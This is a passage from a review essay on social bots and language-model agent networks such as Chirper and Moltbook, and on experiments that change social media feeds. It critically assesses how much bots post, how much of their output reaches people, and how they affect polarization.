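Other simulations show that such results change easily. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier echo-chamber simulation and found a very similar increase in polarization on one type of network (0.590, compared with 0.584 in the original). Showing agents opposing or random views instead of similar ones greatly reduced polarization. The agents' memory design and the language model also affected the results. In a Twitter-like version, the correlation between an agent's belief and its neighbours' beliefs was 0.41, but it fell to 0.19 with a simpler memory design. When the researchers kept the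 original memory but replaced GPT-4o-mini with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, it became slightly negative (−0.11), meaning that agents' beliefs no longer resembled their neighbours'.

Sarangi and colleagues also found that agents with ten posts in the feed and a limit of 20 actions took about 17 actions per session with one recommender and 15.6 with a chronological feed. When the prompt asked them to reason before acting and behave more realistically, they took about two. An operator can therefore change how active a language-model bot is by editing its prompt, perhaps more than a platform can by changing its feed.

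The robustness audit by Michailidis and colleagues, mentioned earlier, kept the opinions of 100 agents fixed and varied what they could see and remember. They report that larger feeds could strengthen echo chambers, but longer memory did not. According to *Agent-based Modeling*, earlier researchers disagreed about whether language-model agents polarize at all. In one study, agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. In another, thousands of agents formed their own networks, and polarization emerged in them. Differences in prompts may explain these conflicting results, because the persona experiment showed that one line in a prompt can be enough to make agents prefer their own side.

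### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network like X, except that every account is a language-model agent. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed about 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents had a persona, called a backstory, and all had a memory of their past actions. They could post, reply, search, follow and unfollow as they chose.

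The agents tended to follow accounts that wrote about similar things. Hashemi and Macy converted each agent's posts into a list of numbers that represents their content and calculated how similar these lists were. By this measure, the accounts an agent followed were, on average, 1.91 times as similar to it as the accounts it didn't follow. Hashemi and Macy write that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but the figure compares average similarities, not the chances of following an account.

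That is still good evidence of homophily in content, and content is closer to a topic preference than party labels are. But it doesn't show that agents deliberately chose similar accounts. An agent that searches for posts about cats will mostly find accounts that post about cats, so it can end up following similar accounts even if it picks among them at random.

Connected agents also became about six times more similar over a year of being connected, both among those with backstories and among the 4,805 without one. Hashemi and Macy regard this as consistent with social influence. However, all the agents might have been converging on the same style, whether or not they were connected. A comparison with unconnected pairs over the same period would help separate the two explanations.

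The growing similarity also makes the homophily result harder to interpret. Hashemi and Macy define an agent's content as the average of its posts. If that average includes posts written after a follow, some of the similarity they treat as present at the time of the follow may have developed later.

The agents' posts also came to resemble their backstories less over time, even though every prompt included the backstory. A language-model bot with a memory may drift from its instructions, perhaps towards the accounts around it, whereas a topic filter keeps working the same way. When Hashemi and Macy trained software to predict an agent's political leaning, adding its neighbours' posts and opinions to its backstory raised the accuracy score from 64 to 69 out of 100, so the neighbours' data added some information, but not much.

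The political results don't show that language-model agents sort themselves by politics more than people do. Among 1,988 Chirper agents with a clear leaning, 1,678 (84%) were liberal and 310 were conservative. Chirper scored 0.78 on a measure of how one-sided an agent's followings were, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for human networks. But if the score runs from 0 for an even mix to 1 for a single side, an agent that followed others at random would already score about 0.69, because most of the agents were liberal. A different measure, which accounts for how many links each group has, gave 0.13 for Chirper and 0.58 for a human network.

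### Moltbook

Moltbook is a network for AI agents, modelled on Reddit and launched in January 2026. People set up the agents, which then post and comment. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first 40 days for *Form Without Function*.

Almost all agents had a public biography, but 97.9% never posted in a community that matched it. Posts also had little to do with the names of their communities. The travel community contained no posts about travel, and posts in the chess community were about other topics.

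There are simpler explanations for this than language-model agents ignoring their personas. Many biographies described only an AI assistant, which doesn't point to any particular community. The coding examples in the platform's instructions always used a community called "general", and 63% of all posts ended up there. The biography is also only an agent's public description. In the simulation by Michailidis and colleagues, private instructions drove behaviour and public biographies hardly mattered. On Moltbook, the owners' private instructions are generally unknown.

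The platform's instructions clearly affected how agents behaved. Every 30 minutes, an agent was supposed to download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell by 88%. General advice, such as staying on topic, had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. On 25 February, Moltbook replaced its advice to be "VERY selective" about whom to follow with more permissive guidance. A platform that writes its agents' instructions could change whom thousands of them follow with a single edit, which no human network can do.

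*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit had let users create communities. Agents on Moltbook concentrated their comments in even fewer communities than Reddit users did, but communities that shared many participants were much less alike in topic on Moltbook than on Reddit. Their average similarity was 0.43 on Moltbook, compared with 0.35 for random groupings, and 0.61 on Reddit, compared with 0.34 for random groupings.

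An agent on Moltbook can therefore have a narrow range of sources without a clear preference for a topic. This differs from the entertainment bots on Weibo, whose range of accounts and topics narrowed together.

The two Moltbook studies seem to disagree about how varied the communities were. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the communities they could assess contained nearly all of them. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the wording of post titles and found less variety within communities than on Reddit. Both findings could be right, since AI and technology was the most common topic in about 80% of communities, and agents may write about different subjects in much the same way.

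Interactions on Moltbook mostly went one way. Only 3.3% of the links formed by one agent commenting on another were returned. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare this with 22% on Twitter, but that figure is for follows, not comments. Di Ciocco and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using comments on both sites, and also found fewer mutual exchanges on Moltbook. On Chirper, Hashemi and Macy found that about 43% of follows were reciprocated, similar to human networks, so one-way contact isn't a general feature of language-model agents.

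There is less evidence about whom Moltbook's agents follow. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that a small minority of agents had most of the followers, and that agents preferred to follow accounts with high karma, the site's reputation score. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and follower count (0.001). A few unusual accounts could explain the difference, since the agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts. It is still unclear whether agents follow one another by reputation.

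### Language-model bots among people

On platforms for people, the documented cases mostly concern what language-model bots write. X's crackdown in July 2026 targeted automated replies, and researchers have studied a comment bot on Weibo. Neither case is evidence of how a bot with a persona chooses which accounts to follow, or of whether the people who follow it end up with narrower feeds.

Moltbook offers indirect evidence about X, because owners had to verify their agents by posting on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked X accounts, nearly all connected to just one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion seems too confident. The typical linked account had no followers, and 98.8% still had the default profile picture. Many may belong to people who joined X only to register an agent, but accounts created in bulk would look the same.

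Hashemi and Macy suggest two ways to detect language-model bots, both based on Chirper, a network where agents met only other agents. Detection software recognized the agents' posts more easily as time went on, and an unusually large number of agents had between 10 and 25 followers or followed that many accounts. A bot that interacts with people might pick up their habits instead, and its operator can change the model, the persona or the number of accounts it follows at any time.

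Results from agent-only networks may not carry over to mixed ones for another reason. On Chirper, an agent's neighbours were also language models, with similar training and ways of choosing. On a platform for people, whether users followed an agent would probably also depend on whether it passed for a person, as it did in the 2023 follow-back experiment on Twitter.

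## What platform data show about bots and people

On real platforms, bots sometimes send a large share of the posts about a contested subject, but people may see very few of them. Most people saw almost none of the posts from Russian influence accounts on Twitter, the best-measured case. The two studies that tracked political opinions before and after contact with such accounts found no clear change. Other studies found differences in the tone of people's posts, their ties to one another and the number of comments they received.

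Almost all of this evidence is observational. Researchers recorded who encountered bots but, unlike in the follow-back experiments, didn't randomly assign people to encounter them. Most of the evidence also covers bots in general, not just those that follow and repost by topic.

### How much bots post

Between May 2016 and March 2017, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites for *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*. They ran the bot-detection service Botometer on a random sample of accounts that had shared these links. It labelled only 6% of the accounts as bots, but these sent 31% of the sample's tweets linking to the articles, or about seven times as many per account as people did.

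Bots were most common among the accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds after it appeared. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. People therefore helped somewhat in spreading the articles that bots shared, although they might have found the same articles elsewhere.

Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, studied about 3.6 million tweets about Catalonia's October 2017 referendum on independence from Spain. They classified nearly one in three accounts as bots, but those accounts sent only 23.6% of the posts. The average bot therefore posted about 0.6 times as much as the average person, compared with seven times as much in the American data. The two subjects may have attracted different bots, but the two groups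 of researchers also used different detectors, and a detector that mislabels many ordinary users as bots will make bots look more common and less active.

The Catalan bots mostly interacted with people by retweeting them, especially people with many connections. The posts they shared generally matched the tone of their camp, and a manual check found that they mainly promoted headlines from prominent news accounts. Stella and colleagues interpret this as strategic targeting that exposed people to more inflammatory content. But a simple bot that reposts popular tweets on one topic would also retweet well-connected people, and the researchers had no data on what people's feeds would have contained without bots. A cluster of hashtags in the pro-independence camp around "sonunesbesties" ("they are beasts") is stronger evidence that the bots did more than echo people, because only bots posted them.

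Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, collected 11,393 posts that Weibo had flagged as misinformation between 2018 and 2024, along with 16,416 accurate posts on related subjects. Their software identified 65,749 (16%) of the 411,635 active accounts that helped spread these posts as bots. On average, bots made up 29.3% of the accounts that reposted a piece of misinformation and 31.1% of those that reposted an accurate post. Among commenters, the averages were 10.9% and 14.7%.

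On Weibo, bots were slightly more common around accurate posts than around false ones. But the accurate posts came from verified news accounts and trending topics, which may attract more bots of every kind, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Results on Twitter also vary. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, the median daily bot score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 for tweets with links to unreliable sources and 0.22 for vaccine tweets overall, a statistically significant but very small difference.

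The figures of 16% and about 30% on Weibo are compatible because they measure different things. The 16% is a share of active accounts, each counted once, including those that only liked or commented on a post. The 30% is an average over posts, so a post with two bots among three reposters counts as much as one with thousands of reposters. Neither figure includes the 541,320 less active accounts that Wan and colleagues left unclassified. If they all belonged to people, the overall bot share would be about 7%.

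### Which accounts attract attention

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied the Catalan referendum again, along with France's Yellow Vests protests of 2018. This time, they classified about four in ten accounts as unverified bots and fewer than 1% as "media", meaning accounts that behaved like bots but had Twitter's verification badge. These included news organizations, journalists and public figures.

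These verified accounts received far more retweets per account than bots or people. Unverified bots retweeted others a great deal but were only slightly more central in the retweet network than people with similar follower counts and activity. However, the verified accounts attracted only a small fraction of all retweets because there were so few of them. Some people could still have seen more from bots than from the media.

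The researchers also tested whether bots had changed which news outlets were prominent. They compared each outlet's rank on Twitter with its rank by web audience, and found that outlets with more bot retweeters tended to do better on Twitter. But those outlets also had more human retweeters, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers measured bots as a share of all retweeters, so it mostly reflected the outlets' general popularity.

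Shao and colleagues tried removing accounts from a retweet network of 227,363 accounts to estimate how much sharing of unreliable articles would disappear. Removing the most influential accounts, most of which were unlikely to be bots, had the largest effect. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. The estimated effects are probably too large, because the method assumes that nobody would have seen the same article elsewhere and shared it.

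According to *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*, the most retweeted 1% of accounts in two opposing communities during Iran's 2021 presidential election had average automation scores of 0.81 and 0.78 out of 1. Either bots had become central to that debate, or the detector gave high scores to human campaigners who tweeted constantly.

### How much reaches people

Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media*, looked for bots among the accounts most closely associated with people's views. They started with more than 4,000 Twitter users whose tweets showed a view on one of seven topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. They trained software to predict each user's side from either the accounts the user retweeted, mentioned or replied to, or the accounts the user followed.

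Bots made up at most 6% of the 1,000 accounts most useful for predicting views on a topic when the software used direct interactions. When the software used follows, bots made up as much as 12% or 13% for climate change and atheism. Human accounts with more than 10,000 followers made up over half of the most predictive accounts in both cases.

If bots influence people's views, these results suggest that people are more likely to encounter them by following them than by replying to them. But the results don't show whether people followed the bots before or after forming their views. Someone who already doubts that climate change is a concern may follow a bot because its posts express the same doubt. The software also predicted views on climate change poorly, scoring about 48 out of 100, so its list of predictive accounts for that topic may be unreliable. Some accounts, possibly including bots,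 disappeared before the researchers could check them.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring what people saw. It linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines during the 2016 election campaign. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organization whose accounts posed as Americans. Researchers usually call these accounts trolls because employees ran many of them, so the study is only partly evidence about bots.

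In the last month of the campaign, the users' timelines contained an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average of four is misleading because 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures over the eight months before the election, and 10% accounted for 98%. If exposure was as concentrated in the last month, the top 1%, or about 15 people, would have had roughly 280 such posts a day in their timelines, and the bottom 90% would have had an average of about one every 11 days.

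Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that the users followed. By election day, these retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of exposures. An exposure means that a post was in someone's timeline, whether or not they read it.

Exposure was also concentrated among people who already leaned the same way. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* similarly reports that bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had lower calculated influence per bot than other bots, probably because so many of their followers already agreed with them.

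### Political opinions after exposure

Eady and colleagues compared each user's answers in April 2016 and shortly before the election. They asked about eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and about the user's general ideology. They also measured how far apart users thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were on these questions. Users with more Russian posts in their timelines didn't change their positions in a consistent direction or come to see the candidates as further apart.

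A small study can miss a real effect, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That is reassuring, but an effect within that limit could still be noticeable. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is six points.

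They also estimated how the vote would have changed if nobody had been exposed. Exposure was associated with a fall in Trump's support of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The people with the most exposure were mostly committed Republicans, so the result might have been different if the same posts had reached undecided voters.

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) uses surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The surveys came from an experiment that paid some people to follow bots with opposing views, and the analysis accounted for this. The researchers found no clear effect of interacting with Russian accounts on any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, political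 ideology and the share of like-minded political accounts that people followed.

That last outcome is close to a measure of information polarization, but only 44 people interacted with a Russian account for the first time between the two surveys. A simple comparison of these 44 people with the 1,106 in the control group has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could have missed moderate effects. A longer comparison, with 213 exposed people and data from 2016 to 2018, also found no effect, but it covered only ideology.

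Bail and colleagues couldn't count people who had seen Russian posts through a friend's retweet, because Twitter had deleted those retweets. In the 2016 data, friends' retweets were the main way people saw Russian posts. Some people in the control group had therefore probably seen them too, which would make any effect look smaller. The researchers tested how much the missing data might matter and concluded it was unlikely to change their findings.

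### Tone and ties during protests

The clearest sign that people change after interacting with bots comes from a study of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. In *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) compared 303 Twitter users who had replied to a bot's tweets in late 2019 with 184 similar users who had not. They tracked both groups for 30 days before and 30 days after the interaction.

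After replying to a bot, users posted more negative tweets than the comparison group did. The effect was strongest among people who had been neutral about the protests and was not significant among opponents. Users tweeted more after contact with political "astroturfing" bots, which imitate grassroots support, and less after contact with other bots.

People's support for the protests hardly changed. About 7% of those who had replied to a bot switched sides, compared with 6% of the others. This is compatible with the fall in tone, because a tweet's sentiment is separate from the opinion it expresses. For example, "It's disgraceful that the government ignores these protesters" is negative in tone but supports the protests. Someone could write many more tweets like that without moving closer to or further from the other side.

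The comparison also has a timing problem, because the same event can lead someone to interact with a bot and to tweet more negatively. Suppose a woman learns that the police have arrested her friend at a protest. She replies angrily to several accounts, one of which is a bot, and her tweets stay negative for two weeks. The arrest caused both, but in the data her tone changes just after contact with a bot. Matching her with a similar user doesn't solve this unless that user also had bad news that day.

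The newest study of this kind, *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026), analysed retweets by core participants in the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd. It compared two days at the peak in June 2020 with two days in September. The more links people's contacts had to bots in June, the less likely those contacts were to stay connected to one another. Communities with denser links between bots and people also lost more of their links between people. Both patterns were strongest among supporters of the movement.

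The researchers conclude that bots may dissolve the ties that movements depend on. Another explanation is that the communities that were busiest at the peak had more activity to lose, so they could have declined more than quieter ones even if bots had no effect on anyone.

| Community | Possible bot–human links present in June | Possible human links present in June | Possible human links present in September | Change in human links |
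|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy at the peak | 60% | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Less busy at the peak | 30% | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The community with more bot links loses four times as much, even though the bots did nothing. The main analysis controlled for how connected each community was in May, before the protests, but not for how connected it was at the peak. Comparing communities that were equally busy in June would be more convincing.

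Even if bots caused the loss of ties between supporters, that loss wouldn't be polarization in either sense. A supporter with fewer ties to other supporters might see a broader range of posts or just fewer posts about the movement, and her opinions might stay the same. The study measured who retweeted whom, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

### A bot that starts conversations

Weibo has its own bot, CommentRobot, which uses a language model to write public comments under people's posts. Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov studied it in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, analysing more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. Posts that received a comment from the bot got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the study's publisher.

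The researchers also ran an online experiment with 348 active Weibo users. According to Gies College of Business (2025), they randomly assigned posts to receive no comment, a human comment or a bot comment. The results supported the finding from the platform data that a bot's comment encourages other people to engage. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of causation than the protest studies provide, at least for the people and posts in the experiment.

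Much of the extra discussion was between people rather than with the bot. Comments that were relevant and included social cues worked best. Receiving a comment didn't make users post more overall. It mainly led them to write more posts related to the bot, so the bot may have mostly changed what they wrote about.

A post can get more comments without anyone's feed narrowing or anyone's opinion changing. A bot that commented only on posts about films could draw more people into conversations about films, and the platform might then show those posts more widely. The same bot could also bring together people who would otherwise never have talked. CommentRobot comments on posts but doesn't repost them or follow accounts by topic, so the study can't show which effect is more likely.

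### When a detector mistakes people for bots

Detection errors could explain some of the conflicting results. In tests, the detector that Stella and colleagues used correctly labelled 99% of bots, but it also labelled 12% of people as bots. The smaller the share of bots in a conversation, the larger the share of people among the accounts it labels as bots. In a conversation with 100 bots and 900 people, it would label 99 of the bots and 108 of the people as bots, so more than half of the accounts it labelled as bots would be human.

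The table shows the same calculation for other bot shares.

| True share of bots | Share labelled as bots | People among the labelled "bots" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 70% |
| 10% | 21% | 52% |
| 25% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 11% |

If the detector worked as well on the Catalan data as in its tests, Stella and colleagues' estimate of nearly one in three would therefore fit a true share of about 25%. But it may have worked worse, because González-Bailón and De Domenico warn that detectors, including theirs, can perform differently on new kinds of data. Their "media" category illustrates the problem, since thousands of verified accounts behaved like bots, many of them belonging to journalists and public figures.

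A bot detector with a high accuracy figure can still mislabel many accounts. Shao and colleagues report a figure of 94% for Botometer, which means that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person 94% of the time. It doesn't mean that 94% of the accounts labelled as bots are bots. On Weibo, the software that Wan and colleagues used classified 85% of test accounts correctly. Its 15% error rate is almost as large as the 16% bot share they found, so the true share could be quite different.

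In the Black Lives Matter network, the share of bots ranged from 42% to 55% depending on the bot-score cut-off. The main results held across those cut-offs, but that doesn't rule out errors common to all of them, such as a very active human campaigner who might score above any reasonable cut-off.

Such errors can bias a study in either direction. Random errors make people who met bots look more like people who didn't, which hides a real effect. But if the detector tends to mislabel aggressive human partisans as bots, the study partly measures contact with aggressive people, and it could find a fall in tone that bots had little to do with.

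### When bots and people react to the same events

Li and colleagues also examined four bursts of tweeting about the climate protests, in five-minute intervals. They used a Granger test, which checks whether one series of numbers improves the prediction of another. In all four bursts, the number of bot tweets helped predict the number of human tweets about half an hour later. In three, the tone of bot tweets also helped predict the tone of human tweets.

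Such a test can't show whether bots influenced people or just reacted faster to the same news. If protesters block a bridge at noon, bots might repost the first reports at 12:05, while most human comments come at about 12:35. Bot activity then predicts human activity even if nobody has read the bots' tweets. To rule this out, a researcher would need a comparison with similar events in which the bots happened to be absent.

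People who encounter many bots also differ in other ways from people who encounter few. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, for instance, the partisan drifters followed more bot-like accounts than the centrist ones did. Simply comparing people with high and low exposure to bots therefore partly compares partisans with moderates. Eady and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each person with themselves at an earlier time, but people with different politics could still have changed differently during the campaign.

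Sudden removals of bots could provide a better test. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* describes a study of Twitter's July 2018 purge of bots, in which radical-right politicians lost the most followers. That study measured follower counts, but another could compare the feeds of people who had followed the removed bots with those of similar people who hadn't. X's removal of 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026 could allow this comparison if somebody recorded people's feeds beforehand.

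### Older data and the missing topic bots

Researchers outside the platforms now find such records hard to get. Bail and colleagues needed account identifiers that Twitter didn't publish. Both protest studies used a service that gave academics access to Twitter's full archive. Li and colleagues argue in the climate study that research on bots requires unrestricted access. Since Twitter restricted access in 2023, few researchers have been able to repeat such work on current data.

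Neither the Black Lives Matter study nor the CommentRobot data are a good guide to how undisclosed language-model bots affect people on X today. The study appeared in September 2026, but its tweets are from 2020, before language models made convincing automated accounts cheap. The CommentRobot data are newer, but they cover one bot that Weibo runs.

None of these studies, including those from 2025 and 2026, isolates bots that select posts by topic. Researchers usually identify a bot from its behaviour and profile, then group it by political side or by a type such as "spammer". They rarely know how it chooses posts, so two bots that repost climate news could belong to the same category even if one selects by topic and the other promotes a campaign.

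The closest match to topic-following bots comes from a study by Carolina Alves de Lima Salge, Elena Karahanna and Jason Thatcher. The Fox School of Business' *How do social media bots disseminate information?* reports their finding that bots mainly search for, collect and curate information from a platform, then distribute it back to the platform. This closely resembles what a topic-following bot does when it reposts. The finding doesn't show how bots affect their followers' feeds.

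## Attempts to widen what people see

A bot that fills its followers' feeds with one topic could also repost things they rarely see. Some researchers have tried this with bots that repost opposing political views, and others have changed people's feeds directly. Several of these experiments broadened what people saw, but the effects on opinions were mostly small or undetectable. In the best-known one, Republicans became more conservative after researchers paid them to follow a liberal bot.

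Many of the newer experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. That gap can shrink without anyone changing their views on immigration or taxes, so it differs from opinion polarization.

### A bot that reposts the other side

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment behind the 2017 surveys that Bail's group later used to study Russian accounts. The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. Each bot retweeted 24 randomly chosen posts a day from a list of 4,176 politicians,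 commentators, media organizations and non-profit groups.

About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans agreed to follow the bot. The researchers paid them up to $18 more to take weekly quizzes about its posts. The bot also posted pictures of an animal twice a day and deleted them before each quiz, and about half of its followers could identify the animal.

At the end, everyone again said how far they agreed with ten policy statements. The table shows the estimated shifts on a seven-point scale, compared with people who received no offer.

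| Who the estimate covers | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the offer | 0.12 more conservative | 0.02 more liberal |
| Those who followed the bot all month | 0.19 more conservative | 0.04 more liberal |
| Those who answered some quiz questions correctly | 0.31 more conservative | 0.05 more liberal |
| Those who answered all of them correctly | 0.60 more conservative | 0.14 more liberal |

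The Republican shifts ranged from 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations and were all statistically significant, while none of the Democratic shifts were.

The table's estimates are larger for people who paid more attention mostly because each lower row attributes the whole group's shift to fewer people. If 316 Republicans moved by an average of 0.12 points, and the bot affected only the 181 who followed it, those 181 must have moved by about 0.21 on average. If it affected only the 53 who answered everything correctly, they must have moved by about 0.7. The published estimates are a little lower but follow the same logic, and the one in the first row is the safest.

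It is also uncertain whether Republicans shifted more than Democrats. The Republican shift was 0.10 points larger, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives this difference a standard error of about 0.05, which makes it borderline statistically significant. The evidence that the two parties moved apart is stronger, since their shifts add up to about 0.14 points.

Bail and colleagues couldn't identify why Republicans reacted as they did. The bots retweeted prominent people and organizations, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, and participants might have responded better to posts from ordinary people. The liberal bot also showed Republicans more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities. The participants were frequent Twitter users who identified with a party, and they might have ignored the bot if they hadn't been paid.

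The shift may also have come from seeing more politics of any kind. Suppose someone saw 100 posts a day, 20 of them political, and the bot added 24 more political posts. Politics would rise from 20% of the feed to 35% (44 of 124 posts). The bot would have widened the range of political sources while narrowing the mix of topics. A second group whose bot retweeted politics from their own side would have helped to separate these explanations.

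### Opposing news outlets

In an experiment published in 2021, Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, and affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, or about one point on a 100-point scale. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this with the Twitter result and notes that Levy used news outlets instead of opinion leaders.

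One experiment measured policy views and the other measured feelings about the parties, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Someone could read the other side's newspaper for two months and come to dislike that side slightly less, but still disagree with its policies.

People may also react differently to different sources. In simulations from *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), more diverse exposure reduces division if people move towards the views they see, but can increase it if they move away. The model isn't fitted to data, so it can't show which reaction is more common.

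During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tested a much larger change on Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that they cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but there was no detectable change in eight measures of their attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

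Another experiment from the same collaboration reduced the number of reshared posts in people's feeds. *Opinion Dynamics* notes that this also had no effect on polarized opinions. Bots' reposts are only a small part of all the reposts in most people's feeds, so if cutting reposts in general doesn't change opinions over a few months, cutting those from bots probably won't either. However, both experiments changed only the participants' own feeds, and a change for everybody might have had a larger effect.

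### Less hostility on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the tone of people's feeds rather than the range of sources. In summer 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention, according to the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*.

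For a week, the extension either moved these posts far down the feed or added more of them. Participants who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The added posts matched the participants' own politics, so hostile posts from their own side were enough to make them feel colder towards the other party.

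A topic-following bot selects posts without regard to politics or tone. If the angriest posts about its topic also get the most reposts, it will still tend to pass them on.

Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, also found that tone affects how people see a debate. They had 122 people spend ten minutes on a simulated platform where 30 language-model agents had debated universal basic income. Participants saw the debate as more emotional and more about group identity when the agents had been confrontational. These perceptions may not lead to a change of opinion, however.

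### Five other ways to rank a feed

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension gave each person either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. Two of these ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also ranked insults and outrage lower. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties, and the fourth replaced them with ones both sides were likely to value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

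Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Support for political violence and empathy with the other party didn't change detectably.

Only two of the five had a significant effect individually. Favouring constructive posts while demoting hostile ones reduced affective polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. The added news made up at most 15% of the feed and matched each person's existing interests, so it broadened people's sources without necessarily introducing new topics.

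A bot could do something similar by keeping its topic but choosing among outlets with different leanings. However, people who received the news feed reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.068 standard deviations) and didn't know more about current events.

The effects may be larger than measured, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones. But only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, but those who stayed for months may not be typical users.

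### Why switching off an algorithm may do little

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on opinions, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

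People who switched to the algorithm also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9 percentage points. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts they had found through it. This could explain why turning it off had so little effect, although people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

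With the algorithm turned off, people in a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. There was no sign that opinions changed.

If follows persist, removing an account from someone's list might work better than changing how the platform ranks posts. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports experiments in which X users were paid to unfollow such influencers. Their feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. This percentage isn't directly comparable with degrees on a scale. If people began at 20 degrees, for example, a 23.5% improvement would be less than five degrees. Unlike adding sources, this approach removes a few accounts and leaves the rest of the feed alone.

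### Moderators among language-model agents

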